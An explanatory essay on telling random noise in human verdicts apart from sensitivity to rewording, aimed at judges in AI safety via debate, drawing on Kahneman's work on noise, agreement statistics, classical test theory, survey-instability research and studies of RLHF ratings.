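# Baseline noise in human verdicts and how to tell it from sensitivity to rewording

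## What it means to judge the same case twice

AI safety via debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person, the debate judge, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. Researchers want to know whether small rewordings of an argument change the judge's decision. But people often give different verdicts when they judge the same case twice with no change to the text, so a verdict that changes after a rewording might have changed anyway.

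*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads all of it and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum and each system is trained to win as often as possible, so the judge's verdict is the training signal for both. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. For their theoretical results, they replace the human judge with a fixed algorithm that returns one bit, true or false. This algorithm always returns the same bit for the same debate, though a person might not.

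"AI safety via debate" gives an example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Side A answers Alaska and side B answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Side A objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and side B replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Suppose the debate stops there and the judge picks Bali. Some weeks later, an experimenter shows her the same debate with the last statement reworded to "For a fee, the passport office will finish in fourteen days." The facts are the same, but this time she picks Alaska.

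This judge's one reversal may have nothing to do with the rewording. Suppose she is torn, and would pick Bali on six readings out of ten of the original text. If she read that same text twice, she would pick Bali then Alaska with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and Alaska then Bali with the same probability, so her verdicts would differ 48 percent of the time. We should therefore expect a reversal about half the time even if the rewording had no effect.

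Examining a single verdict more closely can't show whether it reflects noise or sensitivity to rewording. As Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, noise is a statistical phenomenon, and nobody can identify it in any particular judgment. An experimenter can, however, collect many verdicts and compare two rates. The repeat flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the same judge sees the identical text again, and the reworded flip rate is the share that change when the same judge sees a reworded text. Only the excess flip rate, which is the reworded flip rate minus the repeat flip rate, is evidence about the effect of wording.

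Experimenters who use AI systems as judges can make the same mistake. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows its methods from wargame umpiring, measured how many outcomes changed when one AI judge replaced another. Under one of its two judging methods, replacing the judge seemed to have a large effect, 6.9 percentage points bigger than that of changing the method. But most of this apparent effect also showed up when a single judge was rerun on the same submissions, and the new judge added about 3 points.

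### Where the variation comes from

The standard classification separates noise from bias and comes from the book *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman and Sibony, 2021) illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads too high on average is biased, while one that gives different readings when someone steps on it several times in quick succession is noisy. The book defines noise as unwanted variability. People dispute whether variation in debate verdicts is unwanted, but the classification works either way.

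Level noise is stable variation between judges in average severity. Some courts have "hanging" judges and others have lenient ones. Stable pattern noise is lasting variation in how different judges respond to particular cases. Vasant Dhar's review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives the example of a very lenient judge who is extremely severe toward repeat offenders, and a colleague who is harsh toward people who prey on the elderly. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times, caused by mood, fatigue, the weather or anything else irrelevant to the case.

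An invented table shows all of these. Suppose side A always defends a plan as safe and side B always attacks it, so a judge who often picks A is lenient. Three judges each read the same three debates on two separate occasions.

| Judge | Debate 1 | Debate 2 | Debate 3 | Verdicts for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A, A | A, A | A, B | 5 of 6 |
| Omar | B, B | B, B | A, A | 2 of 6 |
| Lena | A, A | A, B | B, B | 3 of 6 |

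The last column holds the level noise: Ruth is lenient and Omar severe. Occasion noise sits in the cells with two different letters, which are two of the nine, so the repeat flip rate is 22 percent. Debate 3 hints at stable pattern noise. Omar, the most severe of the three, picked A both times there, and Lena, who is milder on the whole, picked B both times. (Two readings are far too few to prove a lasting difference. A judge with no leaning at all gives the same verdict twice half the time.)

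Most real data sets have one letter per cell, which cannot separate Omar's settled view of debate 3 from a passing one. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, arranged yes-or-no labels in a grid of judges and cases, with at most one label from each person on each question. They measured level noise as the standard deviation of the judges' averages. Level noise can be zero even when judges disagree, although Kejriwal and colleagues write that it is zero only if the judges decide identically. If one judge picks A only on the odd-numbered debates and another picks A only on the even-numbered ones, their averages match and level noise is zero, but they disagree about every case.

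*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation oncology, relates total noise, called system noise, to its components as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², with occasion noise included in pattern noise. An oncologist who always draws larger target areas than another contributes to level noise, while inconsistent handling of particular kinds of tumor contributes to pattern noise.

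The size of each component depends on the task. In a 1981 study that Kahneman and Sibony describe, 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. Kahneman and his co-authors hold that differing patterns of assessment are usually the largest source of noise, but differences in level can also be obvious. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled the same 168 images under the same instructions, and their average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

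Separating all the sources of noise requires several judges and repeated verdicts from each. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports such data for AI judges, which scored 1,200 chatbot responses three times each. Differences between the responses accounted for 67.2 percent of the variance in scores. Of the remaining third, roughly half came from differences between judges, both in their overall scoring and in their reactions to particular responses (level and stable pattern noise, in the book's terms), and 46 percent came from differences between repeated runs of the same judge. These proportions may not hold for people, because a fresh run of a model has no equivalent of a person's moods and memories.

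### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two sets of verdicts match. The two sets may come from different judges or from one judge on two occasions. Medical researchers call consistency between judges inter-rater reliability and consistency within one judge intra-rater reliability, according to *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of that literature. For one judge's repeated verdicts, percent agreement is 100 percent minus the repeat flip rate.

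Its weakness is that two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula,

κ = (O − C) / (1 − C),

where O is the observed agreement and C is the agreement we would expect if each judge kept the same overall share of A verdicts but handed them out without regard to the case. Take 100 debates. One judge picks A in 60 of them and another in 50. They both pick A in 40 and both pick B in 30, so O = 0.70. By chance they would both pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and both pick B with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so C = 0.50. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The judges have covered 40 percent of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, which falls short of the 0.6 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as the usual mark of acceptable agreement.

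Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all verdicts fall on one side. *Pander Score* (2026) compared an AI judge's flags with the median rating of human raters on 77 items and found 92 percent agreement. The AI judge had flagged one item and the humans five, with none in common, so they agreed only on items that neither had flagged. Chance alone would give 92.4 percent agreement, so kappa is −0.02.

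Experts show the same pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate individual criticisms from peer reviews. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8 percent of 908 cases, and on whether it came with enough evidence in 88.0 percent of 583. Kappa was only 0.28 for correctness and 0.12 for evidence. These values imply chance agreement of about 80 and 86 percent, which is high because the scientists judged most criticisms correct and well supported.

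That does not show that the scientists were guessing. Kim and colleagues point to a known paradox in which kappa drops sharply when one answer dominates. They prefer another chance-corrected index, Gwet's AC1, which gave 0.82 and 0.86 on the same ratings. When two respectable indices differ by that much, the problem is in the cases. If almost every case in a set deserves the same answer, the set provides little information about whether judges can tell cases apart. Flip rates have the same limitation. A debate judge who always picks side A will never reverse herself, whether or not the debate is reworded, and a low repeat flip rate on one-sided debates does not indicate what the rate would be on contested ones.

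For numerical scores, the counterpart of kappa is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), the same AI judge scored identical slide decks twice, and the intraclass correlation between the two passes was 0.77 in one round and 0.78 in another. The lower bounds of the uncertainty intervals were 0.31 and 0.44.

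### How self-contradiction and disagreement are linked

For yes-or-no verdicts, a short piece of algebra relates inconsistency within one judge to disagreement between judges.

Fix one debate and one text. Each judge has a verdict probability p, the chance that this judge, shown this text, picks side A. If her two readings are independent, she picks A then B with probability p(1 − p), and B then A with the same probability. Her chance of contradicting herself is 2p(1 − p), which is the calculation for the torn vacation judge. Averaged over all judges, with E for the average, the repeat flip rate is

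within = 2E[p(1 − p)] = 2E[p] − 2E[p²].

Now draw two different judges at random, with verdict probabilities p and q. They disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq. Because the draws are independent, the average of pq is just the average of p squared, so

between = 2E[p] − 2(E[p])².

Subtract the first line from the second and what remains is 2(E[p²] − (E[p])²). The expression in brackets is the variance of p across judges. Hence

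between = within + 2Var(p).

On average, two judges must disagree with each other at least as much as one judge disagrees with himself when he judges the same debate twice. The difference between these two amounts measures how far the judges' lasting leanings on that debate differ, which includes both level noise and stable pattern noise. It excludes occasion noise, which is fully captured by a judge's disagreement with himself.

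Suppose half the judges have a probability p = 0.9 of giving a particular verdict and the other half have p = 0.5. The first group contradict themselves at a rate of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and the second at 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, for an average of 0.34. The mean of p is 0.7 and every judge differs from it by 0.2, so the variance is 0.04. Disagreement between judges is the average self-contradiction rate plus twice the variance, or 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42. Most of the disagreement between judges in this population is therefore ordinary self-contradiction.

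Other populations give the same 0.42 for quite different reasons.

| Judges | Verdicts for A | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.7 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Half have p = 0.9, half 0.5 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 0 | 0.42 |

An experimenter who collects one verdict from each judge sees only the columns that never change. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in general that, for pairwise choices, no number of one-off anonymous verdicts can separate noisy judges from divided ones, but repeated verdicts from the same people can. Their formula for the gap is the one above in other units. They also show that repetition alone cannot distinguish a judge who wavers between two real opinions from one who has no preference and, when forced to choose, may in effect choose at random. To tell them apart, the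 experimenter has to let judges abstain.

The algebra assumes that the second reading is independent of the first, and memory breaks that assumption. A judge who remembers her first verdict may simply repeat it, which lowers the repeat flip rate and makes the judges look more divided and less noisy than they are. McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* quotes Kahneman on the cleaner situation, in which people see the same problem twice without recognizing it. Dhar tried to approximate this by grading 120 student projects twice, trusting that with so many he would forget his first grades. *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, gives two weeks as the typical interval for measuring test-retest reliability, the agreement between a person's first and second results. The interval has to be long enough for memory of the first answers to fade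 and short enough that people have not really changed their minds.

The link between the two rates also affects how to design a test of rewording. An experimenter might show the original debate to one group of judges and the reworded debate to another, then pair judges across the groups and count mismatched verdicts. With the half-and-half population above, this design will produce 42 mismatches in 100 pairs even if the wording has no effect. If the same judges read both versions, the figure is 34.

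## The view that a changed verdict is an error

An experimenter can count changed verdicts without deciding whether any are mistakes. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein hold that in professional judgment some changed verdicts must be mistakes. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that if two doctors give you different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. The same is true if one doctor gives you both diagnoses a month apart.

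When debates have right answers, the share of verdicts a judge changes gives a minimum for her error rate. Suppose a judge reads a set of murder mysteries twice. In each, one AI system accuses the butler and the other accuses the gardener, and one of the two did it. If the judge's two verdicts on a mystery differ, exactly one of them is wrong. So if she changes her verdict on 30 percent of the mysteries, at least 15 percent of all her verdicts are wrong, even if we don't know who the murderers are. Her error rate could be far higher, because she can also be wrong both times.

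### A true score plus random error

The idea that chance blurs an underlying value is much older than *Noise*. Classical test theory, the dominant theory of measurement in the history of psychology, writes each observed score as

X = T + e,

where T is the true score and e is random error. *Reliability* gives the example of someone who weighs the same rock several times and gets a different figure each time. The rock might be changing, but the theory assumes that the rock is stable and the measurements are jittery. T is the average over endless weighings, provided that no weighing influences the next. The theory also assumes that errors average zero, that they are uncorrelated with the true score, and that the error on one occasion is uncorrelated with the error on another. The variances then add up:

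variance of X = variance of T + variance of e.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores (X) that comes from true scores (T), or Var(T)/Var(X). If true scores stay the same between two occasions, reliability equals the correlation between the observed scores from those occasions.

For verdicts, we can count A as 1 and B as 0, so a judge's true score on a debate is her probability of picking A. Suppose that probability is 0.9 in half of the debates and 0.1 in the other half. Her verdicts split evenly overall, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The error variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in every debate, which leaves a true-score variance of 0.16 and a reliability of 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. Her repeat flip rate is 18 percent, twice the error variance.

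Random error makes judges look less alike than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses the effect:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of judge 1 × reliability of judge 2).

Take a second judge who is exactly as reliable as the first and leans the same way in seven debates out of eight. Their leanings correlate at 0.75, but their verdicts correlate at only 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.48. An experimenter who observes 0.48 and knows both reliabilities can divide by 0.64 and recover the 0.75. (The political scientist Christopher Achen used a similar argument against Philip Converse in a dispute about why people's survey answers change.)

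The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. If the experimenter had too few repeated verdicts and estimated both reliabilities at 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible. If the judges remember their first verdicts and repeat them, the reliability estimates will be too high and the correction too small.

"Error" here also means only the difference between a verdict and a judge's classical true score, which is the judge's long-run average. The textbook distinguishes this score from the "Platonic" true score, which is the truth. Suppose the gardener did it, and one judge picks the butler nine times in ten. Her classical true score favors the butler, so her one correct verdict in ten has the large error. Calling her variation a mistake about the world requires comparing her verdicts with the right answer.

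### Why less noise can help when nobody knows the truth

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do this with what they call the error equation. Take each judgment's distance from the truth, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The proof is short. Each error is the bias plus some deviation from it, b + d, and its square is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears when we average, leaving bias squared plus noise squared.

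*Noise* gives the example of an invented retailer whose forecasters predict its market share in one region. The average forecast is 44 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a year later the actual share is 34 percent. Bias and noise are both 10 points, so the mean squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. Halving either one would have reduced it to 100 + 25 = 125. But the company could only discover the bias after a year, while the spread of the forecasts was visible from the start. Halving the spread would have lowered the error by 75 whatever the true share turned out to be, as long as the average forecast stayed the same.

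The authors admit this is counterintuitive, because with half the noise, 98 percent of the forecasts are too high, compared with 84 percent before. The gain in accuracy comes from eliminating the worst misses, which count heavily when we square the errors.

This guarantee does not carry over to yes-or-no verdicts. Forecasts can bunch more tightly around their average, but a verdict has to be A or B. Suppose a judge picks the right side with probability 0.6. Her bias is −0.4 and her noise squared is 0.6 × 0.4, so her mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, which is simply her error rate. If she became perfectly consistent by always giving her more common verdict, she would never be wrong. A judge who picks the right side with probability 0.4 would go from 60 percent wrong to 100 percent wrong. Both judges have a repeat flip rate of 48 percent, so we can't tell from their inconsistency which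 of them we are dealing with. Making a debate judge more consistent in this way helps only if she already leans toward the truth. (If judges report probabilities instead of verdicts, the forecasters' arithmetic applies again.)

### What two noise audits measured

A noise audit gives the same cases to many people who are supposed to be interchangeable and measures how much their answers differ. Kahneman first became interested in the subject through an audit at an insurance company. Executives wrote five realistic cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases alone, without knowing the study was about variability. The researchers compared pairs of judgments of the same case and expressed each difference as a percentage of the pair's average.

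The median difference was 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for adjusters. A 55 percent difference means, for example, that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700. Most of the company's executives had guessed 10 percent or less.

These figures measure system noise as a whole. Two or three cases are too few to show whether an underwriter sets high premiums for all risks or only for certain ones, and the reported figures don't separate level noise from pattern noise. No underwriter judged the same case twice, so an unknown part of the 55 percent may reflect underwriters' inconsistency with their own judgments.

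In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers presented sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud to federal judges in their chambers. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and the judges said what sentence the offender should serve. All 208 judges in the analysis wanted a prison term in only three of the cases. In one fraud case, the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

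Because each judge sentenced all sixteen offenders, the researchers could compare the judges' average severity. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein put system noise, the standard deviation of sentences for the same case, at 3.4 years, and level noise, the variation in the judges' averages, at 2.4 years. That leaves pattern noise of √(3.4² − 2.4²), or about 2.4 years.

This pattern noise still includes occasion noise. Clancy and his co-authors distinguished disagreement between judges from one judge's instability over time, and wrote that they had measured only the disagreement. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treated the judges' idiosyncratic reactions as lasting attitudes, an assumption they call optimistic.

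The data offer some evidence that not all of the variation was momentary. Clancy and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the variance in prison terms to the case, 21 percent to the judge's overall severity and 34 percent to interactions, mostly between judges and particular features of the cases. If the interactions were pure chance, the 34 points would be spread roughly evenly over the fifteen independent comparisons that sixteen cases allow, at about 2.3 points each. Instead, judges' differing reactions to robbery as against fraud account for 11.7 points, and their differing reactions to a criminal record account for another 4.8. But each judge gave all these sentences in a single interview, so the data can't distinguish a judge who was angry about bank robbers that day from one who is always hard on them.

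The judges' decision whether to imprison is a yes-or-no choice, so it is closer to a debate verdict than sentence length is. The case accounts for 37 percent of the variance in this decision, the judge's overall severity for 10 percent, and interactions, which mix lasting disagreement with passing inconsistency, for 53 percent.

The same limitation affects the audit procedure that the authors recommend to organizations. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a summary of that procedure, describes participants judging a set of cases once, over perhaps half a day, yet lists occasion noise among the components the analysis can separate.

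### Cases without a right answer

Sentencing is an awkward example for the view that variation is error, because nobody can look up the correct sentence. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat the average of the 208 sentences as if it were the just one, though they acknowledge that it may be biased. They also write that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, where the idea of a true value is hard to apply. The reviewer in Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) drew attention to this caveat. Sentencing looks like that sort of judgment, so the error equation, which the authors call the intellectual foundation of their book, seems not to cover their leading example.

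The sentencing study supports the reviewer here. Interviewers asked each judge to name the main purpose of the sentence in four of the cases, and in most of those four, no majority of judges named the same purpose. Judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public often gave longer terms than judges who wanted to rehabilitate him. Two judges with different aims can hand down different sentences without either misreading the case.

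Kahneman and his coauthors also have an argument that doesn't assume that a true value exists. They think it unfair that a defendant's sentence should depend on which judge gets the case, or on the judge's mood. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is a problem mainly where an organization wants to judge "with one voice." Unfairness is a good reason to want less variation in courts, but it does not show that any particular sentence was wrong.

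For decisions that mix facts and values, they recommend making the factual predictions as accurately as possible before applying values. The vacation debate mixes the two. The passport will either arrive in time or not, so a judge who changes her mind about it has been wrong at least once. But there may be no correct answer to whether Alaska would be nicer than Bali. A single verdict for Alaska or Bali combines both judgments, so an experimenter who sees it change can't tell which judgment changed.

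Prospect's reviewer also objected that errors in opposite directions can have very different consequences. If engineers overestimate the load an elevator can carry, people may die, while an underestimate only wastes money. When nobody knows the true value, getting everyone to converge on one wrong figure could be worse than leaving a spread. The book's answer is to estimate the load neutrally and then add a safety margin. That works for engineers, who can report a number, but a debate judge who only picks a winner can't add a margin.

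In *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Sood that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature, including a study in which diners supposedly chose differently when the calorie count stood to the left of the dish. Gelman was also frustrated that the authors seemed not to know earlier work on variation by people such as W. Edwards Deming, a pioneer of industrial quality control. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, made the same point about Deming and added that the authors give conflicting advice, because they want organizations to choose open-minded judges and then bind them with tight rules.

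These complaints are about the causes of noise and its cures more than its size, and they don't refute the spread of premiums and sentences found in the two audits. Kahneman largely agreed with the complaints about the cures. In a 2022 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, he called the book premature and said that a fair amount of its advice on reducing noise was speculative because nobody had tested it.

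## The view that varying verdicts are not mistakes

Calling a changed verdict an error assumes that the judge had one correct verdict to give. Political scientists and psychologists who study surveys have long doubted this, because people often seem to have no settled judgment on a question and form one when asked. Researchers who collect human labels for AI systems doubt it for a different reason. They argue that two people can label the same sentence differently and both be right.

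### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same American voters answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 voters stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had all answered by tossing a coin.

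Converse could predict a voter's 1960 answer just as accurately from the 1956 answer as from the 1958 one. If voters had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answer should have been a worse predictor, because opinions would have drifted further in four years than in two. He concluded that some voters had fixed opinions, while the rest had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

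Suppose 100 people vote twice on the same question. 30 of them are firm, and the other 70 toss a coin each time. Half of the coin tossers, 35, will vote the same way both times, so 65 voters will look consistent.

Converse tested this model on the third interview. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. Among voters who had not switched, the model predicted a correlation of 0.47. On the question about power and housing, the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The fit was worse on other questions. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of voters had a real opinion about power and housing.

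He also considered whether the random voters might care about the question but be perfectly torn. He thought this absurd, because it would mean that the question left some people certain and everyone else exactly balanced, with nobody in between. He pointed out that a slight change to the question should tip torn people toward one side, while people with no opinion would go on answering at random. If he was right, a torn debate judge and one with no opinion could both have a repeat flip rate of 50 percent, but only the torn judge would respond to a rewording.

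Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that the questions were at fault. A voter who wants public power stations and private landlords has a firm opinion but no good way to answer a question about "electric power and housing." Achen treated each answer as a stable opinion plus an error caused by vague wording, and estimated that this error explained nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. He also found that different kinds of voters varied only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which weakens the case for blaming the inconsistency on uninformed voters.

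Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) describe scholars as still divided along these lines. Converse had some evidence that the questions were good enough, because voters who had raised a subject without prompting gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it. But Achen's account explains the pattern over time just as well, because a stable opinion measured with a fresh error at each interview also gives the same correlation over four years as over two.

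Yes-or-no answers make the two accounts very hard to tell apart. Imagine 100 voters who all have real opinions and give answers that match them about 77 percent of the time. Between any two interviews, 35 of them will switch, and about 48 will give the same answer in three interviews. Converse's mix of 30 voters with firm opinions and 70 who answer by coin toss produces the same two numbers. A fourth interview would barely help, because 36 voters would be consistent throughout in the first case and 39 in the second.

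### Judgments built on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered another explanation in 1995, which he called the construction of preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarize it as the claim that people build a preference from whatever seems relevant when they have to choose, rather than already having a complete ranking of their options. People who choose option A over option B sometimes give B the higher score on a numerical scale. They also choose differently when they hear about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate," although the two mean the same thing.

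Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, turned a similar idea into a model with three assumptions. Most people hold reasons on both sides of most issues. They answer a question by averaging the reasons on their mind at that moment. Those reasons come to mind partly by chance, but people are more likely to think of something that has come up recently, including in the survey itself.

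The torn vacation judge fits this model well. Suppose she knows ten things about the two trips, six favoring Bali and four favoring Alaska. If only one comes to mind when she decides, she picks Bali six times in ten, and her repeat flip rate is 48 percent, as before. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, she picks Bali two times in three, and the rate is 44 percent. If all ten come to mind, she always picks Bali. Her knowledge and tastes are the same in each case, and she never misreads anything.

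On this account, noise and sensitivity to wording both arise because the judge draws a fresh sample of reasons each time she reads a text, even if the text is identical. Rewording the text makes some reasons more likely to enter the sample. For example, "For a fee, the passport office will finish in fourteen days" might remind her that Bali is expensive.

Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37 percent of Americans were willing to allow communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 percent when interviewers asked beforehand whether Russia should admit American reporters.

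In 1987, interviewers asked 457 people about government jobs, public services and aid to black Americans, and spoke to 360 of them again a month later. Among people who described what had gone through their minds right after they answered, between 36 and 48 percent showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those who had to talk about the issue before they answered, roughly 75 percent did. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

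The remarks people made right after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70. The remarks may reveal the reasons for the answers, or people may have been justifying answers they had already given. When the remarks came first, the correlation was only about 0.40, though Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to errors in recording the answers. They don't regard the correlations as conclusive.

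They object that Achen's account leaves the error unexplained. If error makes up half or more of the variance in people's answers, they write, then "measurement error" is just another name for variance that nobody understands.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both Converse's explanation and Achen's. They asked people the same two-way question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. The question was usually a choice between two candidates described by lists of attributes. On average across 53 surveys, 23 percent of people changed their answer. To test whether bad questions were the cause, Jenke and King fixed known flaws in four questions from a national election survey. Instability rose slightly on two and fell slightly on the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They also tested Zaller and Feldman's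 idea by putting the same priming question before the main question each time they asked it, so that the same reasons would be fresh in people's minds. This made almost no difference.

Jenke and King attribute varying verdicts to "intrinsic human stochasticity," by which they mean that people's choices are noisy and vary even when their opinions don't. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better candidate and asked them to vote in four races. The best policy is to vote for A every time, but 45 percent of people didn't. Across eight experiments of this kind, an average of 50.5 percent didn't follow the best policy.

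But people can split their votes without contradicting themselves. Someone who gives A three votes and B one may be hedging on purpose, and might do the same tomorrow. The main surveys don't rule out constructed judgment either, since nobody has a settled preference between two candidates they have only just read about. Jenke and King accept that averaging over passing considerations may be one source of the randomness. The results are also partly consistent with Achen's explanation. Instability ranged from about zero on a question about gender to 53 percent on a long question about environmental regulation, although the latter's seven-point scale gave people more ways to differ from their first answer.

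### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this literature to the ratings that developers use to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers, and developers train the system to produce answers that people would rate highly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before combining these ratings, developers should check whether they express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

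- A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. They would discard these ratings or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information about what she cares about, but she might respond differently in another context.
- A measurement artifact results from a failure of the process, such as a rater who did not read the answer. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
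- A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, even if she has not fully worked them out. Developers can train on these.

It isn't possible to tell from a single rating which kind it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same chatbot at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then sorted the cases by hand.

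| Response type | Example of a rated answer | Ratings by one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

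Non-attitudes make up 57 percent of these 44 cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because they were inconsistent, so the figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. If the cases had come from 100 repeated ratings, the 25 non-attitudes would be 25 percent of the repeats, and if they had come from 1,000, only 2.5 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't provide a base rate.

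The sorting also depends heavily on what the answers were about. The researchers classed a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no reason to have a preference about the exchange, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that class. Someone who gives "Hi there!" a 10 and later a 100 may have no opinion about greetings, or she may have been rating the whole conversation or slipped with the mouse. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

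They also give a broader count, in which the two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20 percent). But they matched these pairs by the similarity of the prompts, and the rater saw the same answer both times in only 65 of the 136. In the rest, one answer may have been better than the other. They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in raters' scores, and they take a shift that large to be more than ordinary noise. But if the shifts follow a bell curve centered on zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation however consistent the raters are.

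The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts are. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs equivalent, and in 16.7 percent of the 281 comparisons on those pairs, the person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

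Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these gaps as constructed preferences that depend on surface wording. But 16.7 percent corresponds to how often verdicts flip when the question is reworded. Without identical repeats, we can't subtract the rate at which verdicts flip when the wording stays the same, so the wording could account for all of these gaps or for none.

The results for each pair give some idea of what may be going on.

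| Subject of the two prompts | Ratings over 30 points apart | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | +1.1 |
| Reactor controls | 24.2% | −14.9 |

On the app prompts, more than a fifth of people changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the average hardly changed because the increases and decreases canceled out. Ordinary noise would produce this pattern, but so would a rewording that pushed people in opposite directions. The reactor prompts are better evidence that wording affects ratings, because noise alone is unlikely to lower the average rating of 91 people by 15 points. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a request to "maximize reactor power output" may sound less sinister than one to "rapidly increase reactivity," so the raters could have been responding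 to a real difference in meaning.

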